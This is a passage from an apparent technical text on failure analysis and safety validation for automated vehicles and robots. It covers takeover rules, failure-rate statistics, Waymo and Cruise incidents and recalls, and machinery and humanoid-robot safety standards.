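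At Level 3, the user is allowed to look away, so the system has to establish that the user is present, awake and able to respond. Detecting open eyes with a camera is weak evidence that someone absorbed in a film could understand the traffic within ten seconds.

### Rules for takeover and unresponsive users

ISO 23792-1 requires a Level 3 motorway system to keep driving for "a sufficient time" after a request to intervene. The standard's list of basic functions does not give this time in seconds. If the user does not respond adequately, the system must stop the car. The standard includes tests for an unresponsive user, a vehicle ahead braking hard and an obstacle in the lane.

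The standard also addresses wrong responses by the user. It requires the system to minimise the risk of giving up control in traffic before confirming that the user has taken over. One test checks that the system disengages when the user steers. Another checks that it keeps operating after the user brakes, so a startled tap on the pedal need not leave the car with no one steering.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. If the user does not respond to a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning an automatic stop, but it may begin immediately after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. It must monitor for signs that the user is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must treat the user as unavailable and issue a warning.

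Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot follows this pattern. The driver has ten seconds to respond, according to Good Morning America. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The exception for severe failures matters in the running example. If the pilot cannot reliably measure the gap after its radar fails, holding 110 km/h for ten seconds to give the user time could be more dangerous than slowing at once.

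### Remote staff

Robotaxi operators can move the fallback person to a control centre, where staff can work in shifts and under supervision. But a remote person has to understand the scene from video, and at 110 km/h a vehicle travels 15 m during a half-second delay in the link. A remote driver could not reliably prevent a collision two seconds away. Remote staff are better suited to helping a vehicle that has already stopped or slowed down safely.

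One person can help many vehicles only if the vehicles rarely need help at the same time. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles produces 100 requests an hour, and each request takes one person three minutes to handle. On average, five people are busy. If requests arrive independently and ten people are on duty, fewer than 4% of requests have to wait.

If a power cut disables traffic lights across a city and 200 vehicles request help within a minute, the same ten people need an hour to clear the queue, and the average wait is about half an hour. Planning for average demand fails here because the requests have a common cause, just as multiplying the failure rates of two sensors fails when they share a power supply.

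San Francisco had such a surge during a large power cut in December 2025. Waymo reported that its robotaxis could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation. A backlog of these requests delayed some responses and contributed to congestion. Hiring more staff would shorten such queues, but a power cut can also disrupt the mobile network that connects staff to the vehicles. Each vehicle therefore needs to be able to reach a safe stopping place without a reply.

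## Estimating failure rates from tests and vehicles in service

One way to estimate how often the motorway pilot fails is to drive it for a long time and count the failures. This works for failures that occur every day in a large fleet. For the rare failures that kill people, even huge mileages are weak evidence, especially when the software keeps changing.

### Miles without a failure

If failures occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is exp(−λn). At a rate of 3/n this is exp(−3), or about 5%. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. This "rule of three" also gave the earlier figure of 300 staged encounters needed to show that the pilot misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians.

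Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound after one event is 4.74/n.

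The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout. In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. But a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September was no longer in use by mid-November, after roughly 16 million miles. Even if no one had died in those miles, they could only show that the release caused fewer than one death per 5.3 million miles, a limit 17 times the national rate.

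That release is a good argument for discarding all earlier miles after every update, even though doing so seems too strict when most of the code stays the same. By Waymo's account, a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour interacted with an older rule, and cars began driving past stopped school buses. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, but miles driven on the old software could not have revealed the fault because it did not exist before the update.

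### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a car before road testing begins, from hazard analysis, simulation and the record of similar designs. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires engineers to make only a limited statement about the failure rate. It then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that statement.

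Suppose the target rate is p and the engineers are confident, with probability θ, that the true rate is no higher than a smaller value ε. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the car meets its target is at least

θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)].

The table shows the miles needed to reach 95% confidence if p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that.

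| Confidence before driving (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence reduces the required driving by almost three-quarters. If the evidence is weak, the method requires more driving than the rule of three, because it assigns all the remaining probability to failure rates just above the target, which take the most driving to rule out.

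The method's weak point is θ, the engineers' prior confidence that the failure rate is below ε, because raising it from 50% to 90% without new evidence reduces the required driving by 224 million miles. The method also becomes much more conservative after a failure. If the engineers have claimed only that the rate is probably below ε, the least favourable distribution may assign all of that probability to a rate of zero. A car with a zero rate cannot fail, so one failure completely cancels the prior evidence. To avoid this, the engineers must also justify a lower limit on the rate.

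Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that using the old version's results as the prior for a software update can be too optimistic, even if the engineers are certain that the new version is more reliable.

### Fault injection

Engineers can learn how the pilot responds to a radar failure more efficiently by causing the failure than by waiting for it. Hardware fault injection involves disconnecting a sensor, shorting a pin or lowering the supply voltage. Software fault injection involves flipping bits in memory, stopping a program, or delaying and repeating messages. For example, repeatedly replaying the radar's last message reproduces the frozen radar without damaging the sensor.

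Injecting failures can greatly reduce the testing needed. To show by driving alone that the pilot violates a safety goal fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the limit for ASIL D, engineers need 300 million hours without a violation, or 33 billion km at 110 km/h. The radar fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so for radar failures engineers need only show that the pilot mishandles fewer than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, this requires 30,000 injected failures, all handled correctly, which an automated test bench can run in three weeks at one per minute.

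Those 30,000 failures have to resemble the ones that occur in service. If 2% of real radar failures are of a kind that nobody injected, the test doesn't measure detection of that 2%, which is 200 times the permitted share. Engineers also have to leave injected faults that have no effect out of the count. Suppose they flip 10,000 bits, 9,000 of the flips do nothing, and the pilot detects 990 of the other 1,000. Its detection coverage is 99%, but counting the harmless flips as successes would give 99.9%.

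Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. For hardware, field data can supply that rate. Engineers can inject a perception network's errors in the same way, but the rate of those errors depends on the roads the vehicle drives on and is much harder to find.

### Searching for rare failures

Many dangerous events require a rare combination of conditions, such as a radar freezing just as the car ahead brakes in heavy spray, and random simulation seldom produces one. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, a learning program chooses disturbances at each time step, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The program receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the most likely ways for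 the system to fail.

This is useful for debugging, since a collision that requires only ordinary braking and a short radar dropout deserves attention before one that requires five coincidences. But it does not give a failure rate, because a search might find one path to a collision with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and miss a thousand others with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each, which together are ten times as likely.

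Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from simulations of conditions in which failures are common. Engineers weight each failure to correct for how much more often it occurs in simulation than in service.

In the running example, the pilot needs one second to notice the frozen radar, switch to the camera and brake, and it has about one second to spare. Suppose an overloaded computer adds a random delay, exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1 seconds. The cars collide if this delay exceeds one second. The exact probability of a collision is exp(−10), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is easy to check.

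Direct simulation would produce about one collision in 22,000 runs. Now draw the delays from an exponential distribution with a mean of one second instead. About 37% of runs end in a collision, and each collision with delay t gets the weight

10·exp(−10t) / exp(−t) = 10·exp(−9t),

which is the true probability density of that delay divided by the density used in the simulation. Suppose that four of ten runs exceed one second:

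| Extra delay | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.05 s | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.25 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.60 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.30 s | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The weights add up to 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by all ten runs gives 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the true value. That is reasonable for ten runs, since direct simulation would almost certainly have given zero. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the answer takes about 1,330 runs, whereas direct simulation needs 2.2 million, roughly 1,650 times as many.

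Real traffic has many random variables, and choosing the distribution to sample from takes most of the effort. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to behave aggressively at the most safety-critical moments and naturally otherwise. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

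Such speed-ups apply only to failures that the simulator can represent. If the chosen distribution almost never produces heavy spray, the estimate can leave out collisions in spray and still have a small standard error. Similarly, the answer in the one-variable example is exact only if the delays are exponential, and real computer delays often have a longer tail.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

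Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers on some outcomes. According to figures that Waymo publishes from its mandatory crash reports, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. In its operating areas, it had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

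The published figures imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, it had none in 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

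Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The total of 271.3 million miles does not support a firm conclusion about deaths, although it is very close to RAND's 275 million. It combines years of driving with different software, and Waymo considers it too small for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

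An overall crash rate also combines failure modes that have little to do with each other. The next table shows injury crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

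Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the injury crashes that Waymo sorts by type. The figures include crashes regardless of fault. In many of these crashes, an inattentive human may have hit a robotaxi from behind, but some could have happened because the robotaxi braked hard for an object that wasn't there. Only the false braking is a failure mode that Waymo's engineers can fix, and the table doesn't show how many crashes it caused.

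Other failures don't appear in the crash record. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where the motorway pilot would drive. It also excludes cases in which a car breaks a safety rule without crashing.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before, given the fleet's mileage.

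Waymo's engineers had by then noticed that the company's cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to the release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software already had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

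No part had broken and both features had a sensible purpose, so an FMEA of either feature could easily miss the problem. STPA is more likely to find it, since "the car moves off while the stop arm is out" is an unsafe control action.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. On 24 November, NHTSA sent Waymo an email that referred to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software.

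Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, but two or three more violations followed. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. According to the US accident investigation agency's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), the car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another case on 25 March.

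In the January case, the same hazard had a different cause. The November fix stopped the software from treating a clear road for the bus as more important than staying still, but it could not prevent a person in a control centre from misreading a video. A recall remedy normally addresses a cause of the behaviour that concerns the regulator and the children, so it can work as intended and still leave the hazard in place.

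NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate, on 6 November 2026. It found that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix was completed on 17 November 2025, but gave no total. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that 2,895 vehicles were under review and mentioned 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure matches the one in the email of 24 November, only a week after the fix, so the full number of incidents is probably larger.

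The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a better fix, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence.

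People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin school bus on 12 January, and Waymo may do better than people on average. This still seems a poor reason to tolerate the behaviour in Waymo's cars, because the company can correct it in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### One fault in every car

At the failure rate in the running example, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 12 hours a day would have about four radar failures a day. Each failure would affect one car and make the other 2,999 no more likely to fail. A software fault, however, is present in every car from the day of the update. In the recall reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect.

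A single event can therefore justify recalling a fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles because of that one event. The event showed how all of them would behave in the same water, whereas a burst tyre would have been a reason to inspect only one car. Narrowing the ODD is often the fastest response to a failure mode with no known fix yet. The same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather the cars could drive, while its engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

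Cars with the same fault also tend to fail together. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that entered closed freeway construction zones and kept driving at speed. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April, when they failed to recognise ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. The software had either not recognised the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

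Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it detects a possible one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The 13 events fell on only three days. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the expected number of events over the same mileage would be 7 to 22. If each day's events shared a single trigger, there were only three independent observations, and the interval for the expected number of triggers is 0.6 to 9, which is far wider relative to the count. A manufacturer that ignores the clustering will be much too sure of its failure rate. It will also underestimate how many events can happen on the worst day, when one misplaced row of cones could affect every car on that road.

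An advantage of shared software is that a fix can quickly reach every vehicle. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days after the school-bus incidents, whereas a recall of privately owned cars for a faulty radar can take years to reach every car.

### The San Francisco power cut

A response that is reasonable for one car can cause trouble when many cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars flooded its remote staff with requests for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

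Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, though not all of these were at dark signals. The cars coped for several hours, but at about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars ended more than 96% of the long stops by driving on, and staff had to retrieve the rest.

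Emergency services also faced delays. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

None of this would appear in a crash rate. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an alarm for surges in requests and a way to alert all cars in an area to a power cut so that they send fewer requests.

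Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but each car then decides more by itself. In the January school-bus case, a car that needed to keep waiting drove on because of a remote answer. During the power cut, cars were held up waiting for remote answers when they needed to move. The right default depends on the hazard, so it should be chosen in the failure analysis for each situation rather than by a general rule about caution.

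In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has long argued for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition, suggests that a car may be closer to Level 3 than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car that treats other robotaxis as ordinary traffic may wait behind one that is waiting for the same overworked assistant.

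### Moving after a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The robotaxi moved about 6 m towards the roadside with the woman trapped underneath, adding to her injuries.

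Pulling out of traffic is normally the safer minimal risk condition, and much of the criticism of automated cars concerns their failure to do it. In this case the fallback caused harm, because it was safe only if the car correctly identified what it had hit and where the person was. By contrast, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency number and only later directed the car to the kerb.

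Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars would stay still in similar cases. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small test fleet could easily go years without such a collision, and even a fleet driving two million miles a week would have one only every five to 50 weeks. Engineers would do better to stage the crash with a dummy and check that the car stays still.

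## Failure analysis and autonomy levels for robots

Cruise's remedy was to keep its cars still after a collision, which was possible because a stopped car needs no power to stay stopped. A factory robot arm bolted to the floor also stays still without power because its brakes lock the joints. But a drone without power falls, a walking robot topples over, and a surgical robot may stop with its instrument gripping tissue. Engineers can use the same failure analysis for all these machines, but they cannot assume that the same state is safe for each.

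### When cutting the power is dangerous

The table gives one failure mode for each machine.

| Machine | Failure mode | Effect of cutting power | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Sensor that detects people goes silent | Brakes hold the arm still | Cut the power |
| Inspection drone | Radio signal disappears | Drone falls | Fly back and land |
| Walking robot | Link to the safety controller drops | Robot topples over | Reach a stable pose, then cut the power |
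| Surgical robot | Joint sensor gives implausible values | Instrument stays inside the patient | Hold still while staff release it by hand |

The factory arm is the simplest case because its controller can respond to a lost sensor signal as it would to a person entering the work area, by stopping the arm. This halts production but normally hurts nobody. However, if the arm has already trapped a hand against a table, locked brakes keep the hand trapped, so the FMEA also needs a row for freeing a person.

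A drone that loses power at a height of 50 m hits the ground after about 3.2 seconds at 113 km/h, ignoring air resistance. The mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe flies back when its signal fails, so it must still have a working position estimate and enough battery for the return. Its hazards included hitting mine equipment and, in the worst case, causing a fire or explosion.

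The walking robot in the table is Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how it added an external safety controller to Digit. This introduced a new failure mode, because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped in a controlled way. Its deployed robots still work behind barriers whenever their movement or balance could endanger people.

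A surgical robot can hold still, but the operation cannot wait indefinitely. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US medical regulator from 2000 to 2013. Surgeons switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of the reports and restarted the system in 3.1%. The reports do not give a failure rate because reporting was incomplete, but they show that the surgeon's ability to finish without the robot is part of the safety design, much like the driver's ability to take over in a Level 3 car.

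### Failures in the field

The best-known records of robot failures are now two decades old. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, combined ten studies covering 15 models of ground robot used for search and rescue or by the military. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. At a constant failure rate, a robot would have had a 26% to 67% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure.

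The causes of failure differed greatly between studies. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things, while in another, 54% were in the control system. One robot's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, especially after 20 years of hardware improvements.

Newer robots have fewer public records of this kind. Agility's account of Digit is valuable because it describes a failure mode and a remedy, but it omits the hours of operation and the number of falls, so nobody outside the company can calculate from it how much the onboard controller helped.

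### Performance levels

Machine builders grade safety functions, such as stopping when someone opens a gate, under the standard ISO 13849. The grades, called performance levels (PL), run from a to e, and each corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts the upper limit of each range into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
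|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

A dangerous failure here means that the safety function would not work if needed. In a factory with 1,000 arms running continuously, each with a PL d function at the upper limit of the allowed failure rate, one such failure would occur somewhere in the factory about every six weeks. An injury would also require somebody to enter the danger area before anyone noticed the failure.

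Designers choose the required level by judging how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. These criteria resemble the severity, exposure and controllability ratings used to determine an ASIL. According to IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, designers must initially assume that the machine has no protective measures, so that a planned safeguard does not reduce the level required of it.

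The level a design achieves depends on its structure, the reliability of its parts, the share of dangerous failures that its self-tests detect, and its protection against common-cause failures. IFA describes a system that scores this last factor on eight countermeasures, and a design with redundancy or self-testing needs at least 65 of 100 points.

The standard's simplified calculation then assumes that common causes account for 2% of dangerous failures. Suppose a stop function has two channels that each fail dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and that self-tests promptly detect the failure of a single channel. With a common-cause share of 2%, both channels fail together 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is PL d. Hauge and colleagues estimate a share of 15% for measuring instruments on oil and gas installations. At that share, the rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only PL c. The share may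 be lower for factory electronics than for offshore instruments, but the value assumed can change the PL.

### The 2025 standard for factory robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, used to require PL d with a two-channel structure for safety functions generally, regardless of the robot's size. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2025 edition puts a robot in Class I if its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, its maximum speed is 250 mm/s and its maximum force is 50 N. These must be limits of the machine itself, not limits imposed by its safety software. Class I robots need only PL b. All other robots are in Class II and still need PL d, but they can now use a simpler structure if the safety function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

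The force limit comes from research on when pressure begins to hurt. That is sensible for a bare arm, but the classification does not cover any attached tool. A Class I arm holding a blade can cut someone with far less than 50 N, so the company that builds the complete system has to reassess the risk.

That company may also find that PL b is too low. In one example from Ferraro and colleagues, a protective stop combines an arm stop at PL b with a gripper stop at PL c. Both must work, so their failure rates add, and the combination cannot be better than PL b. The company can add a separate external safeguard or choose a better arm, but a better gripper would not raise the level.

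Part 2 of the standard, which covers complete applications, now lists default levels for individual functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop and for limiting speed. The protective stop presumably has a higher level than the emergency stop because people rely on it every time they approach the robot, whereas the emergency stop is a backup. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment.

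Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have been presumed to meet the EU safety requirements it covers. But this does not help with most of the machines in the table above, because Part 1 (ISO, 2025) excludes airborne and medical robots, and the standard does not address the risks of a robot that has to balance.

### Standards for robots that can fall

When a rigid pole 1.7 m tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 28 times the Class I speed limit. A limp humanoid would fold as it fell, but the example shows why a slow robot can still be dangerous. The default emergency stop in ISO 10218 ends all hazardous machine functions, but a walking robot has to keep moving its joints to avoid a dangerous fall.

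An IEEE study group (2025) concluded that existing safety standards assume a fixed or stable base. The one partial exception was R15.08-1, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, which does not exclude legged robots but considers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. ANSI, the US standards body, lists R15.08-1 as reaffirmed in 2026.

The IEEE group also argued that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because whether a robot falls depends on what it is doing, the floor, the load and any push. It recommended measuring how often the robot succeeds and analysing functional insufficiencies as car makers do.

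An illustrative calculation supports the group's argument. Suppose a humanoid has to recover its balance 20 times an hour, and 1% of the time somebody is close enough to get hurt. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous falls per hour, the upper limit for PL d, it must fail to recover less than once in 200,000 attempts. By the rule of three, engineers would need 600,000 tests without a failure to show this, so keeping people behind a fence is much easier to justify.

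The first international safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It will cover industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced, but not robots used in homes or public places. ISO plans a separate part on integrating the robots into applications. The draft had reached committee review by mid-2026. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

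Performance standards are arriving sooner. The technology site iXBT reported in September 2026 that the first international test standard for walking robots had been published. It includes trials on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily. They require a robot to update its posture estimate at least 200 times a second and to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time. They also recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people.

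Most of these measure nominal performance. A robot that only just meets the grasping requirement could fail 50 times in 500 attempts, and the success rate does not distinguish a missed grasp from a heavy object dropped on somebody's foot. The speed recommendation reduces the force of a walking collision but does little about a fall. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry has proposed formulating at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety.

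### Detecting failures while the robot works

Many newer robots use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A robot using such a policy can fail without any error message, for example by repeatedly closing its gripper beside a cup. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) trains a detector only on successful runs, and the detector raises an alarm when a new run looks too different from them. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) instead uses the policy's internal signals and trains on both successes and failures so that the detector can also work on new tasks.

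Both use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. In a simple version, engineers record the highest alarm score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

Even a good failure detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a robot attempts 500 tasks a day and fails at ten, a detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes would raise about nine correct alarms and 25 false ones. Each false alarm delays a factory arm by a few seconds, but an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre may cause a walking robot carrying a load to fall. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on how safely the robot can stop.

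Detecting a problem is also easier than finding its cause. In June 2025, the Japanese lunar lander Resilience made a hard landing after its laser range finder gave wrong altitudes during the last few kilometres. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri et al., 2025) cites this case and proposes a way to diagnose such faults without a second sensor. The system predicts the results of a set of image checks under each possible fault, then compares these predictions with the actual results.

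It updates the probability of each fault by Bayes' rule. Suppose three faults are equally likely, and a check gives a result that has a probability of 0.6 if the lens is damaged and 0.1 under either of the other faults. The probability of lens damage rises from 33% to 75%. Getting the same result again raises it to 95%, or less if the two images are nearly identical.

The system can also move the robot to gather more evidence about a fault. If a spacecraft turns slightly, rocks shift across the camera image while a mark on the lens stays in place. Han and colleagues tested this in a simulated flight around an asteroid with three faults, a spinning camera, a broken lens and poor lighting. Every method they compared, including simple thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that moved the spacecraft identified the mild ones.

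These results come from a few simulated cases, and Han and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The method also assumes that only one fault is present and that it is on the list. A spacecraft usually has time to turn and look again, but a humanoid that updates its posture 200 times a second would make 80 updates in 0.4 seconds. Hardware tests could also give different results. When Farrell and colleagues studied a robot arm for capturing space debris, its run-time monitors detected injected faults, but physical tests exposed problems that had not appeared in simulation.

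### Scales of autonomy

No autonomy scale for robots is as well established as the SAE levels are for cars. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), developed by a working group led by NIST, rates a robot by the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. A robot that often needs help scores lower on independence, but ALFUS has no separate rating for what the robot does after a failure.

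*Medical robotics* (Yang et al., 2017) sets out the usual autonomy levels for surgical robots, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). At Level 1 the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control, at Level 2 it performs particular tasks, and at Level 3 it proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from. At Level 4 it makes decisions under a doctor's supervision. The levels describe who decides, but not how quickly the surgeon must take over or what the instrument does in the meantime. This omission matters little at Level 1 but much more at Level 3, where the surgeon may not have their hands on the controls when a joint sensor fails.

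The IEEE group took the opposite approach in one of its proposed scales, which grades only how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- At Level 0, the robot cuts power to everything immediately.
- At Level 1, it uses brakes to absorb its remaining energy.
- At Level 2, it curls up to reduce the area it endangers.
- At Level 3, it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state. A sub-level requires enough backup power to do so.
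- At Level 4, it always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by leaning away from people.

This scale is much more useful for failure analysis, but a higher level does not always mean a safer robot. Level 0 is adequate for many factory arms but dangerous for a humanoid. The group would also classify a robot by the highest level it can reach, which could hide important differences between failure modes. For example, a humanoid may choose a safe place to fall when a leg motor fails, but collapse blindly when its vision computer fails. Grading each failure mode separately would avoid this.

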